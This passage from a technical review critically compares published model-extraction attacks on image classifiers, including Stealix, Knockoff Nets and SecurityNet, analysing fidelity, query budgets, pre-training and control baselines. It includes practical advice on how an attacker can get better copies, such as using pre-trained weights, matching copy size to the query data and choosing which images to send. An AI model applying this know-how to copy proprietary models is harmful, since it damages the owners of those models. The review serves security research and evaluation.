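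This explains the reversal, but not why both copies score so far below the victim's 82.7%. The victim trained on the same 1,464 images and scored more than twice as high, but it started from ImageNet weights and the copies probably did not. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop on Caltech-256 when they removed the copy's pre-trained weights.

An attacker can download ImageNet weights for free. If both copies had started from these weights, they would probably have done much better, and their ranking might have changed. The PASCAL VOC result therefore shows only that 10,000 generated images can be more useful than 1,464 real ones to a copy that appears to start without pretrained weights, not that generated images are better than the victim's own data in general.

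The "upper bound" also depends on the query budget on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10 it is 76.7%, while Oliynyk and colleagues obtained copies with more than 90% accuracy from hard labels for 45,000 original images. The bound is useful for comparing images when queries are few, but a copy made with more queries or better training could exceed it.

### The images behind the Knockoff baseline

The Knockoff row gives results for a weak version of the original attack. Zhuang and colleagues sent CIFAR-10 pictures to the EuroSAT, PASCAL VOC and DomainNet victims, and EuroSAT pictures to the CIFAR-10 victim. The CIFAR-10 victim could therefore only label pictures of fields, rivers and housing estates as animals or vehicles.

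Orekondy and colleagues had sent far more varied photographs to the model they were copying, received probabilities back, and used pre-trained models for their copies. CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT each have only ten classes and small images. The PASCAL VOC images in this experiment have 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

The choice of CIFAR-10 pictures for Knockoff affects how impressive Stealix looks. Even with them, Knockoff came second on DomainNet with 39.3%, ahead of the three other attacks that use Stable Diffusion. An attacker who could send 5,000 varied ImageNet photographs, or search the internet for pictures similar to the seed images, might have done considerably better. The experiment shows that Stealix beats an attack using a narrow, badly matched set of public pictures, but not whether generated images are better than the public photographs an attacker would choose.

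### What ten DomainNet classes leave out

Zhuang and colleagues used only the first 10 of DomainNet's 345 classes in alphabetical order to keep the experiment manageable. This leaves 14,312 images, about 2.5% of the dataset, and makes the task much easier. A random guess is right 10% of the time instead of 0.3%, and the victim model and its copy don't have to distinguish an object from most of the classes that look like it.

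Attacking all 345 DomainNet classes would also require 345 seed images and, at 500 queries per class, 172,500 queries instead of the 5,000 needed for ten classes. Stealix took 6.3 hours for the ten EuroSAT classes on one graphics processor. If the time grew in proportion to the number of classes, the full DomainNet task would take about nine days. A determined competitor could manage that, but nobody can infer from the ten-class score how accurate the copy would be.

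The single score of 48.4% also doesn't show how accuracy differs between styles. If Zhuang and colleagues kept all 500 game drawings per class, these make up about 35% of the images, far more than paintings or clip art. A copy that recognised photographs and game drawings but little else could have the same overall score as one that was moderately good at all six styles. A researcher would need to report the accuracy for each style to test whether the attack carries over from the seed image's style to the others.

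### Medical images

Zhuang and colleagues ran the same comparison on two medical datasets, where they expected Stable Diffusion to be less helpful. PatchCamelyon contains images of tissue with or without a tumour, and RetinaMNIST contains retina scans sorted into five grades of diabetic eye disease. Knockoff again used CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Source of query images | PatchCamelyon (2 classes) | RetinaMNIST (5 classes) |
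|---|---|---|
| Victim's own accuracy | 91.2% | 61.7% |
| Victim's training images | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Knockoff | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| DFME | 50.0% | 46.1% |
| ASPKD | 60.1% | 55.3% |
| Real Guidance | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| DA-Fusion | 61.5% | 56.7% |
| Stealix | 62.2% | 58.0% |

On PatchCamelyon, the Stealix copy has a relative accuracy of 0.68, but this falls to 0.30 after subtracting the 50% that guessing would achieve. Stealix leads Real Guidance by 0.4 points. The paper does not give the spread of the three runs for these datasets, so there is no good reason to call one attack better than the other.

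The RetinaMNIST copy's relative accuracy of 0.94 is the highest Stealix score in the paper but one of the least informative. Even DFME reached 46.1% on this dataset, although its copies performed close to chance on several others. This suggests that one grade accounts for a large share of the test scans, so a copy can score well by predicting that grade most of the time. If that strategy gives about 46%, correcting for it lowers Stealix's relative accuracy to 0.76.

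On PatchCamelyon, methods with a pre-trained image generator outperformed Knockoff and DFME. On RetinaMNIST, however, ASPKD did slightly worse than Knockoff, and Real Guidance equalled it. The results therefore only partly support Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that such methods still outperform Knockoff and DFME on medical images.

The gains are probably small because Stable Diffusion is poor at generating images that look like retina scans. Zhuang and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that the most valuable models are often in specialised fields. If so, their attack is weakest where a provider may have most to lose, at least until attackers have generators that can produce realistic images for those fields.

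### A downloadable content-moderation model

In their last test, Zhuang and colleagues attacked a classifier they had not trained themselves. It labels pictures as safe or "not safe for work" and was one of the four most downloaded image classifiers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Its model card, Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*, describes a vision transformer that was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then for this task. The data used in the second stage are not public.

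The test is more realistic than the others because the researchers chose neither the victim's architecture nor its training images, but it is still not an attack on a live service. Zhuang and colleagues cite the downloadable version of Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection*, not the one hosted on Replicate, a service that runs models for customers. The model's weights are available under a permissive licence, so anyone can copy it without an attack.

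The victim model correctly classified 92.0% of a public test set of 100 safe and 100 unsafe pictures. With 1,000 queries and one seed image per class, the Stealix copy reached 73.0% on the same set, compared with 62.3% for DA-Fusion. Real Guidance reached 50.0%, the same as guessing, because it failed to generate unsafe pictures.

The copy made about 54 mistakes on the 200 pictures and the victim made 16, a difference of 19 percentage points in accuracy. The two models must therefore have given different answers on at least 38 pictures, and they may have differed on as many as 70. These results do not support Zhuang and colleagues' description of the copy as "effectively replicating the victim model". *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, repeats both the result and the phrase. A website that replaced the original filter with this copy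 would misjudge more than three times as many pictures, if its pictures resembled the test set.

The results support the more modest claim that the copy learned something about the task from very few real examples. It scored 23 points above guessing, well outside the margin of error of about 6 points. It is less clear how much of this came from the victim, because the researchers did not train a control model for this test.

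Fidelity, meaning how often the copy gives the same answer as the victim, would have been a better score here. The labels on the 200 pictures reflect someone else's definition of unsafe, so some of the victim's 16 mistakes may be differences of definition. The researchers could have measured fidelity directly by running both models on thousands of unlabelled pictures.

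## Experiments that vary one condition at a time

Papers often differ in several factors at once, so *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, does not rank methods across papers. A few studies avoid this problem by keeping the attack simple and varying its conditions. The most systematic is *Attackers Can Do Better*, in which Oliynyk and colleagues ran 180 configurations of one basic attack against each of three victims.

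All three victims classify CIFAR-10 images and return only hard labels. One is SimpleNet, a small network with about 5 million weights. The other two are ResNet-34 models, one trained from random weights and the other from ImageNet weights.

The 180 configurations combine three copy architectures, three sets of images, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing queries. The SimpleNet copy starts from random weights, while the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 copies start from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker sends CIFAR-10 training images, pictures from CINIC-10, or pictures generated with Stable Diffusion from prompts such as "swan photo". CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and combines CIFAR-10 pictures with downsized ImageNet photographs.

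### Why a more accurate victim allows higher fidelity

The victim's effect is easiest to see when the copy and the images stay the same. In the table below, the copy is always a pre-trained ResNet-18 that learned from 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The last two columns are calculated from the joint accuracies reported by Oliynyk and colleagues.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Victim's correct answers reproduced | Victim's errors repeated |
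|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 95.28% | 91.71% | 97.9% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-34, from random weights | 93.61% | 95.29% | 93.40% | 97.7% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.14% | 95.39% | 95.44% | 97.0% | 43.7% |

The copy's accuracy hardly changes, but its fidelity rises by 3.7 points from the least to the most accurate victim. To see why, let v be the victim's accuracy, r the share of its correct answers that the copy reproduces, and w the share of its errors that the copy repeats. Fidelity is then

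F = v·r + (1 − v)·w.

The copy reproduces almost all of the victim's correct answers and less than half of its errors, so r is much larger than w. When the victim becomes more accurate, some of its errors become correct answers, which are easier to copy. If r and w stay the same, each extra point of victim accuracy adds r − w points of fidelity. For the copy of SimpleNet, that is 0.979 − 0.227, or about 0.75 points. Raising the victim's accuracy from 91.76% to 97.14% should therefore raise fidelity by about 4 points, close to the 3.7 observed.

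The errors are probably hard to copy partly because the attacker rarely sees them when the queries come from the victim's own training set. With 45,000 CINIC-10 pictures, the ResNet-18 copies repeated 43% to 47% of the victims' errors, which fits this explanation. However, these copies were also less accurate, so more of their mistakes would have matched the victims' by chance.

A more accurate victim can make an attack look better in a comparison between papers. The attack on the pre-trained ResNet-34 has the highest fidelity in the table, and the attack on SimpleNet has the lowest. Relative accuracy reverses the order, with 1.04 for SimpleNet and 0.98 for the pre-trained ResNet-34. Yet the attacker used the same method on each victim and got equally accurate copies. A lead of two or three points in either score therefore means little if the victims' accuracies differ by several points.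 Researchers can avoid the problem by attacking the same victim, or reduce it by reporting joint accuracy so that readers can calculate r and w.

The rule fails for generated images. With 45,000 of them, all three copy architectures had their lowest fidelity against the most accurate victim. The ResNet-18 copy reached 78.8% fidelity against SimpleNet, 77.3% against the ResNet-34 trained from random weights and 74.0% against the pre-trained one. Fidelity fell because r in the formula dropped from 82.5% for SimpleNet to 75.1% for the pre-trained victim, which outweighed the gain from higher accuracy.

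This may be because the pre-trained victim's answers contained little the attacker didn't already know. The victim assigned 96.8% of the generated validation pictures to the class named in the prompt, compared with 88.5% for SimpleNet. Oliynyk and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they limit their claim about accurate victims to strong attackers.

### The attacker's images and query budget

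The choice of images had a larger effect than the choice of victim. This table gives accuracy and fidelity for a pre-trained ResNet-18 copy of the ResNet-34 trained from random weights, with queries chosen at random:

| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% / 82.5% | 71.3% / 71.5% | 66.1% / 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% / 88.5% | 82.2% / 82.2% | 69.4% / 69.5% |
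| 10,000 | 92.0% / 91.0% | 84.8% / 84.7% | 73.7% / 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% / 92.4% | 87.3% / 87.5% | 76.3% / 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% / 93.4% | 89.4% / 89.6% | 77.1% / 77.3% |

A thousand CIFAR-10 images produced a better copy than 45,000 generated images. *SoK* recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity. Here, an attacker needs at most 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to reach 85% fidelity, but between 10,000 and 20,000 CINIC-10 images. The attack with generated images doesn't reach 85% within the budget, and increasing the queries from 20,000 to 45,000 adds only about one percentage point.

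Even the CINIC-10 result may overstate how well an outsider would do. CINIC-10 includes pictures from CIFAR-10, so unless these were removed from the query set, some of the queries came from the victim's own dataset. The pre-trained ResNet copies had also been trained on ImageNet, the source of CINIC-10's other pictures.

An attacker without a proper test set may also misjudge how closely the copy matches its victim. Oliynyk and colleagues set aside 5,000 images from each source as a validation set to check progress. With generated images and 45,000 queries, the copy in the table agreed with its victim on 92.9% of the validation images but only 77.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. With CINIC-10, agreement was lower in validation, at 77.9%, than on the test set, at 89.6%.

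The study infers that CINIC-10 is more complex than CIFAR-10, that the generated set is less complex, and that more complex images produce better copies of the model. The inference is weak because the study includes only one dataset of each kind. CINIC-10 also contains real photographs, which may matter more than complexity.

Active learning, which uses a provisional copy to pick each new round of images, helped most with a medium query budget. With 10,000 generated images, it raised the fidelity of the ResNet-18 copies by 3.3 to 5.2 points, depending on the victim. Against the ResNet-34 trained from random weights, fidelity reached 78.6%, higher than with 45,000 images chosen at random. With 1,000 queries, the change in fidelity ranged from −1.8 to +1.9 points, perhaps because the provisional copy had learned too little to rank the images.

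Data-free attacks are said to need millions of queries. One by Beetham and colleagues reached 78.7% accuracy with 20 million hard-label queries. Oliynyk and colleagues compare it with their own attack, which reached 78.5% with 10,000. But their attacker knew the class names, wrote prompts for 31 kinds of bird and used an image generator trained on real pictures, so the saving in queries came from extra knowledge as well as better selection.

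Adversarial images made using good copies rarely fooled the victim model. Oliynyk and colleagues made the images with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that flips the copy's prediction, and measured transferability scores from 0% to 16%. They suspect that the changes were too small to affect the victim.

### The copy's architecture and starting weights

With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the ResNet-18 copy had higher fidelity than the larger ResNet-34 copy against all three victims. With 45,000 queries, ResNet-34 did better against every victim and with every kind of image, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should match the copy's size to the amount and complexity of the query data, not to the size of the victim. The pattern is plausible, though some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

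SimpleNet made much worse copies than ResNet-18 when queries were few. When the target was the ResNet-34 trained from random weights, SimpleNet reached 51.0% fidelity with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82.5% for ResNet-18. With 45,000 images, the gap shrank from 31 points to 2. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, because the ResNet copies were pre-trained on ImageNet and SimpleNet was not. The study includes neither a pre-trained SimpleNet copy nor a ResNet copy trained from random weights, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of pre-training.

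The same limitation affects the advice on pre-training. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that attackers start the copy from the same kind of weights as the victim, either random or pre-trained. Their evidence is that SimpleNet, which starts from random weights, copied the pre-trained victim less faithfully than the other two. The difference was at most 1.1 points with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, but 17 points with 45,000 generated images, where SimpleNet's fidelity was 51.0% compared with 68.3%.

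The advice doesn't hold for pre-trained copies. A pre-trained ResNet-34 copied the SimpleNet victim with 92.0% fidelity, while a SimpleNet copy trained from random weights, as the victim was, reached 90.6%. An attacker who can download suitable pre-trained weights should therefore generally use them, however the victim was trained.

### Confidence scores and hard labels

Oliynyk and colleagues let their victim models return only hard labels, so their experiments don't measure how much confidence scores would help an attacker. But they also collected results from earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, including several that tested both labels and confidence scores. The table includes attacks by Atli, Yuan, Pal, Gong, Sanyal, Beetham and their colleagues. It gives fidelity for the attacks by Pal and Gong, and accuracy for the rest.

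| Attack | Images | Queries | Confidence scores | Hard labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atli and colleagues | Unrelated | 100,000 | 88.2% | 53.6% | 34.6 points |
| Pal and colleagues | Unrelated | 10,000 | 77.3% | 64.2% | 13.1 points |
| Beetham and colleagues | Generated | 20 million | 91.3% | 78.7% | 12.6 points |
| Yuan and colleagues | Generated | Not reported | 80.8% | 69.6% | 11.2 points |
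| Sanyal and colleagues | Generated | 8 million | 91.2% | 84.5% | 6.7 points |
| Gong and colleagues | Unrelated | 10,000 | 77.8% | 75.4% | 2.4 points |

The benefit of confidence scores ranged from 2 to 35 points. Hard labels are probably least useful for unrelated photographs, because their top class is almost arbitrary. Gong and colleagues may have lost so little by using only hard labels because their attack is designed to reconstruct images like the victim's training data, for which a single label is more informative.

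Other differences between papers can outweigh the advantage of probabilities over hard labels. With 1,000 original images, an attack by He and colleagues reached 82.3% accuracy using probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 84.5% with the same number of hard labels and a victim of nearly the same accuracy. Differences in the copies and their training evidently made up for the less informative labels.

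### SecurityNet's test of 389 public models

Three victims are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of architecture and pre-training. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead attacked 389 models that other people had published. (The first author is not the Zhang of *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*.) Their SecurityNet database contains 910 image classifiers, most of them "benchmark models" built to be as accurate as possible.

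The attacker had half of the victim's training images and received a probability for every class. The researchers trained the copy, a ResNet-18, for 30 passes through the data. They appear to have started from random weights, because they attribute the better results of Orekondy and colleagues on birds to pre-trained models.

| Victims' dataset | Copy's accuracy relative to victim's | Correlation between victim's and copy's accuracy |
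|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.95 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | −0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Not given | −0.87 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | −0.84 |

On all four datasets, copies of more accurate victims tended to be less accurate. On ImageNet, the victims averaged 73.1% accuracy and their copies 36.3%. For most ImageNet victims with accuracy above 75%, the copy did not exceed 40%. The copy of RegNetY-320, a network with about 145 million weights, reached only 25.6%.

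Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack is ineffective if the victim is too complex, but 25.6% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The copy itself also seems partly responsible for the low score. In the ImageNet experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, a larger network trained with human labels for a tenth of the photographs reached 61.2%. The SecurityNet copies had answers for five times as many photographs and scored much lower, even against average victims.

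A comparison on CIFAR-10 also suggests that the SecurityNet attack was rather weak. The SecurityNet copies averaged 80% of their victims' accuracy with 25,000 queries and full probabilities. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, SimpleNet also started from random weights but reached 88% to 93% with 20,000 queries and only hard labels. The SecurityNet results are therefore better evidence of which victims are harder to copy with a fixed, rather weak attack than of how well a determined attacker could do.

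The opposite pattern appeared among models published with security research, mostly studies of adversarial images. In a group of these models with low accuracy on CIFAR-10, the correlation was +0.998, and many copies' predictions closely matched their victims'. When a copy nearly always gives the same answer as its victim, their accuracies must be close, so more accurate victims produce more accurate copies.

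Zhang and colleagues suspect that these victims behave differently because their makers did not train them fully. Another possible cause is adversarial training, in which a model's owner adds adversarial images to the training set to make the model resist them. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) tested this factor alone by training SVHN victims with and without such images. The attacker sent ImageNet photographs, received probabilities and trained a copy with a different architecture.

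The ordinary victim had 96.1% accuracy, and its copy reached 57.2% after 15,000 queries. The adversarially trained victims were almost equally accurate, at 96.3% to 96.5%, but their copies reached 59.4% to 65.4%, up to 8 points higher. With 50,000 queries the gap mostly disappeared, with the ordinary victim's copy at 84.3% and the others at 84.1% to 86.8%. Two rows of the results are identical at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which may be a transcription error, but the other rows show the same trend.

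### Why the studies disagree

*Attackers Can Do Better* suggests that more accurate victims can be copied more faithfully, while SecurityNet suggests that they are harder to copy. The papers' different scores don't explain the conflict, because the copy's accuracy and its fidelity had a correlation of 0.991 across the 389 SecurityNet victims. Fidelity must therefore also have fallen for the more accurate victims.

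The copy's starting weights are a better explanation. A pre-trained copy can learn a victim's correct answers from few examples, so its fidelity rises as the victim answers correctly more often. A copy with random weights needs more examples and may fail to reproduce a sophisticated victim's behaviour. The results for SimpleNet copies fit this account. With CIFAR-10 images, their fidelity was 90.6%, 91.4% and 90.3% against the three victims, in order of increasing accuracy, so it was no higher against the most accurate victim.

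Two other differences probably contribute. Oliynyk and colleagues tuned the training of their copies, while SecurityNet trained all its copies on one schedule. SecurityNet's victims also cover a much wider range of architectures and tasks than the other study's three CIFAR-10 classifiers, which have at most 21 million weights. Since accuracy, size and training method vary together among published models, the correlations don't show which of them makes a victim harder to copy.

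Results also differ on whether a larger copy does better. In the Knockoff Nets experiments, it did. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with a larger network, WRN-50, average accuracy fell by 5.8% on SVHN, 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100. Pre-training could explain this difference too, because the Knockoff Nets copies started from ImageNet weights. *Thief, Beware* likewise found that a larger copy did worse when it started from random weights and was trained with 100,000 queries. A large network without pre-training needs more data or longer training, and 30 passes through half of a small dataset may not be enough.

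This explanation accounts for most of the results, but nobody has tested it directly. A decisive test would be to attack the SecurityNet victims again, using pre-trained copies of several sizes and a tuned training schedule. Copies pre-trained on ImageNet would work for the CIFAR and SVHN victims. For ImageNet victims such as RegNetY-320, those copies would already have been trained on the victim's task, so researchers would need copies pre-trained on other photographs.

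### Victims fine-tuned from foundation models

Many model owners now start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge collection of images, and adapt it to their own task. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) tested whether such classifiers are easier to copy. It compared four sizes of ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet with three vision transformers (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L) pre-trained on the 14 million photographs of ImageNet-21K.

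The victims returned hard labels, and the attacker sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs. In the main experiments the copy was a ViT-L, the largest of the transformers, with only its last layer trained on the victim's labels. The victim's owner either trained only the last layer or fine-tuned all the layers. The table covers a selection of the victims, and each cell gives the victim's accuracy and the copy's fidelity.

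| Victim | CIFAR-10, last layer only | CIFAR-10, all layers | Indoor67, all layers | Caltech-256, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.7% / 73.2% | 96.5% / 90.9% | 75.6% / 41.3% | 76.8% / 44.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.6% / 75.4% | 98.4% / 93.1% | 82.6% / 49.5% | 88.7% / 61.7% |
| ViT-S | 86.4% / 82.3% | 98.3% / 94.0% | 87.0% / 56.0% | 93.4% / 62.3% |
| ViT-B | 94.1% / 91.1% | 98.3% / 91.1% | 86.2% / 54.0% | 95.1% / 57.0% |
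| ViT-L | 97.6% / 94.3% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The paper's main result is that fidelity was 94.3% for the ViT-L victim but 73.2% for the ResNet-18 victim. The two victims differ in accuracy by 17 points, which explains much of the gap. The copy of the ResNet-18 victim was 83.0% accurate, higher than the victim itself, so its low fidelity doesn't mean it was a worse classifier.

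When the owners fine-tuned every layer, all the CIFAR-10 victims had similar accuracy, and ResNets and transformers became almost equally easy to copy. On Indoor67 the transformers remained easier to copy, but they were also more accurate. On Caltech-256, ViT-B was the most accurate victim, but its copy had lower fidelity than the copy of ResNet-101. Neither set of results consistently supports Raj and Varma's conclusion that transformer victims are more vulnerable both when every layer is fine-tuned and when only the last layer is trained. Even when the owners trained only the last layer, the copy of the Caltech-256 ResNet-101 had higher fidelity (56.8%) than the copies of ViT-S (54.2%) and ViT-B (54.7%).

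In that setting, the copy of the ViT-L victim had the highest fidelity on all three datasets, probably because the attacker started with most of the victim's weights. If the owner trains only the last layer of a public ViT-L, the other layers stay identical to the public version. An attacker who starts from the same ViT-L then needs to imitate only the last layer, which has about 10,000 weights for ten classes, compared with 303 million in the full network. The copy is still not exact, because random ImageNet photographs may provide little information about the victim's classes. On Indoor67, the ViT-L copy reached only 60.5% fidelity.

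Raj and Varma report this pairing twice, in the main results and in a supplementary comparison of identical architectures. The two scores differ by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2 points on Indoor67 and Caltech-256, so gaps of that size between victims may be due to chance.

Foundation models can also help the attacker when the victim is an ordinary network. Against the ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10, a copy based on CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and text, reached 77.1% fidelity, compared with 64.5% for a ResNet-34 copy. But on Indoor67 and Caltech-256, the ResNet-34 copy matched or beat the transformer copies against some of the smaller victims. Against a ViT-B victim on Indoor67, the ResNet-34 copy reached only 25.4% fidelity, compared with 46.8% for the ViT-L copy.

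No study from 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison with newer foundation models or with victims of equal accuracy. Thesia and Suthar still used ResNet-34 victims pre-trained on ImageNet. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) measures the fidelity of four older attacks on a different architecture, in which artificial neurons communicate through discrete pulses.

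## Controls that show how much the copy owes to the victim

A copy's accuracy depends both on what it learned from the victim and on what the attacker already had, such as pre-trained weights, relevant photographs, an image generator or the names of the classes. To separate the two, researchers need a control model, which is a classifier the attacker could have made without querying the victim. Most of the experiments described so far have no such control.

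### The gain from querying

Suppose the copy has accuracy a, and the attacker could have built k control models with accuracies c_1 to c_k. The gain from querying is

G = a − max(c_1, …, c_k).

G should be the copy's score minus that of the best control, because an attacker with no access to the victim would have used that control. If G is negative, the attacker would have done better without the queries. A control that researchers train themselves should have the same architecture, starting weights and training schedule as the copy. The ImageNet baseline of Jagielski and colleagues is a control of this kind, and their best copy scored 2.0 points higher.

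An experiment in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* shows how the calculation works. The victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy that returned probabilities. The attacker had 5,000 of the victim's 50,000 training images and filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with images of random pixels. The copy reached 82.56%, a relative accuracy of 0.86. A model trained on the 5,000 images alone reached 79.21%. Its labels also came from the victim, but the researchers found that the true labels worked about as well, so it can serve as a control. The gain is 82.56 − 79.21, or about 3.4 points.

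The gain can also be expressed as a share of the gap between the control's accuracy and the victim's, (a − c)/(v − c). The same formula corrects relative accuracy for guessing, with the guesser's accuracy in place of the control's. Here it gives 3.35/16.33, or 0.21, so the extra queries closed about a fifth of the gap. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on the gain is about ±1 point, so the random choice of test images doesn't explain a gain of 3.35 points. Variation between training runs could add to the uncertainty.

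### Which control fits which attacker

| Control | What the attacker has | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on the attacker's own labelled images | A labelled collection for the same task, as a competitor might have | What the victim adds to that collection |
| A model trained on the query set with labels from paid annotators | Relevant images and money, but no labels | Whether the victim's answers are better training labels than people's |
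| A model trained on generated images labelled by their prompts | The class names and a public image generator | What the victim adds to the generator |
| A public image-text model such as CLIP, without further training | The class names | What the whole attack adds to a free download |

CLIP can act as a classifier because it measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The attacker writes a short description of each class and gives each image the class whose description matches it best.

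The control has to match what the attacker knows. For example, paid annotators cannot replace the victim when the query photographs are unrelated to the victim's task, because a picture of a desk shows none of the 200 bird species they would have to choose from. The copies in Knockoff Nets still learned from the victim's answers to such pictures.

Sometimes the images an attacker sends already have labels. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 89.4% accuracy after training on a victim's answers to 45,000 CINIC-10 pictures. The attacker could have trained the same network on CINIC-10's own labels without sending any queries, so the 89.4% alone doesn't show that the victim contributed anything.

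For generated images, the control is data augmentation, in which the attacker trains without querying the victim and labels each image with the class it was generated for. Zhuang and colleagues compare Stealix with data augmentation in an appendix. Querying changes a label only when the victim assigns the image to a different class from the intended one. On EuroSAT, the victim assigned only 41.0% of the images from InstructBLIP's prompts to the intended class, so querying changed the labels of the other 59.0%. On CIFAR-10, the best Stealix prompts had a consistency of nearly 100%, so a control trained on those images would use almost the same labels as the copy.

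Even that control would depend partly on the victim, because Stealix uses the victim's answers to improve its prompts. Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback by removing it and deriving the prompts from the seed images alone, though the victim apparently still labelled the pictures.

| Copy's accuracy | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
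| Without feedback | 60.1% | 26.7% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| With feedback | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Difference | 5.8 points | 13.3 points | 15.8 points | 9.2 points |

Feedback may not account for the whole difference. The full method builds its prompts from many different images, which makes its pictures more varied. An attacker might get some of that variety by changing the prompts at random. A control that did so would show how much of the improvement required the victim.

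An image-text model would be an especially relevant control for Stealix, because the attack already uses one (OpenCLIP) to refine its prompts. An attacker who knew the class names could use it to classify the test images. The Stealix attacker doesn't know the names, but could give each test image the class of the most similar seed image. Neither method needs any queries to the victim. The Stealix copy gets about half of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong, so a good image-text model might well beat it, in which case the gain from querying would be negative.

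### Access to images like the victim's

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* examines how much attacks depend on images from the victim's own distribution. The researchers gave the attacker between 0% and 50% of the victim's training images and filled the rest of the query budget with random pixels, house numbers from SVHN or pictures from CIFAR-100. In another version, the attacker had 20 million queries generated by the data-free attack DFME.

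The extra queries helped most when the attacker had few relevant images. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, they improved the attack's accuracy by up to 50%. With half of the training set, the copy reached 92.09% without any extra queries, and these added at most 1.4%. The value of probabilities over hard labels shrank in the same way:

| Training images the attacker had | Other queries | Copy's accuracy with hard labels | Copy's accuracy with probabilities |
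|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Random pixels | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 500 | House numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 5,000 | Random pixels | 81.31% | 82.56% |

The researchers then compared three sources of labels for the attacker's share of the training images: the victim's probabilities, its hard labels and the true labels. Copies trained on the three were almost equally accurate, and with 30% of the training images they also learned at about the same speed. When the attacker had only 5%, the probabilities helped somewhat. Tests on Caltech-256, birds and indoor scenes mostly gave similar results.

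*Beyond Labeling Oracles* concludes from this that a victim mostly serves as a "labeling oracle", a supplier of labels for images the attacker already has. The paper argues that current evaluations credit the attack with accuracy that comes from the attacker's data, so the practical threat is often exaggerated. To support this, it compares the attacks to active learning, where researchers also try to learn a task from as few labels as possible. On CIFAR-10, the best active-learning methods improve accuracy by up to 7% when they label 5% of the images. Since clever selection helps so little there, it is unlikely to explain the much larger successes that some attacks report.

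The result of the label-source comparison is not very surprising, because the attacker's images came from the victim's own training set. The victim's hard labels were bound to be nearly identical to the true ones, and its probabilities could add little information. New images from the same distribution would be a better test, because the victim makes mistakes on them and its predictions are less confident. The paper suggests that such images might work equally well for the attacker, but its main experiments don't test this.

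The results are also consistent with a large gain from the victim's labels. An attacker with 500 relevant images and 49,500 pictures of house numbers reached 75.33%, about 4 points less than an attacker with 5,000 relevant images and no others. The pictures of house numbers gave most of the benefit of 4,500 more relevant images, though no annotator could have labelled a house number as an animal or vehicle.

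To find out why irrelevant queries help, the researchers altered the victim. When it was confident about an image, it answered normally. Otherwise, a second program gave a plausible but false answer. This program gave similar images similar false answers, so that the attacker couldn't easily tell which answers were false. Against this victim, most of the benefit of the extra queries disappeared, and some copies did worse than those trained without them. Evidently, the attack had relied on what the victim's answers to irrelevant images revealed about its real task.

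This supports the paper's explanation, but it doesn't show that attacks on ordinary victims must fail. At one of the stricter settings, the altered victim also gave false answers to 15.9% of the legitimate CIFAR-10 test images, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. The researchers present the change as a measuring tool, not a defence. Their conclusion that an attacker can't save on both data and queries applies to victims whose answers to irrelevant images are uninformative, and the unaltered victim's answers to such images were informative.

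### Overlap between the queries and the victim's classes

An attacker has an advantage if the query set contains the victim's classes. Atli and colleagues counted how many of each victim's class names also appear in ImageNet, the source of their queries. They also trained a detector to distinguish ImageNet photographs from the kind of image the victim classifies, since the two are less alike the more easily they can be told apart.

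| Victim's dataset | Class names also in ImageNet | ImageNet images detected | Victim's own test images recognised | Copy's relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 42% | 63% | 56% | 0.97 |
| CUBS (birds) | 1% | 93% | 93% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96% | 96% | 0.93 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | None | 99% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Diabetic5 (retina scans) | None | 99% | 99% | 0.75 |

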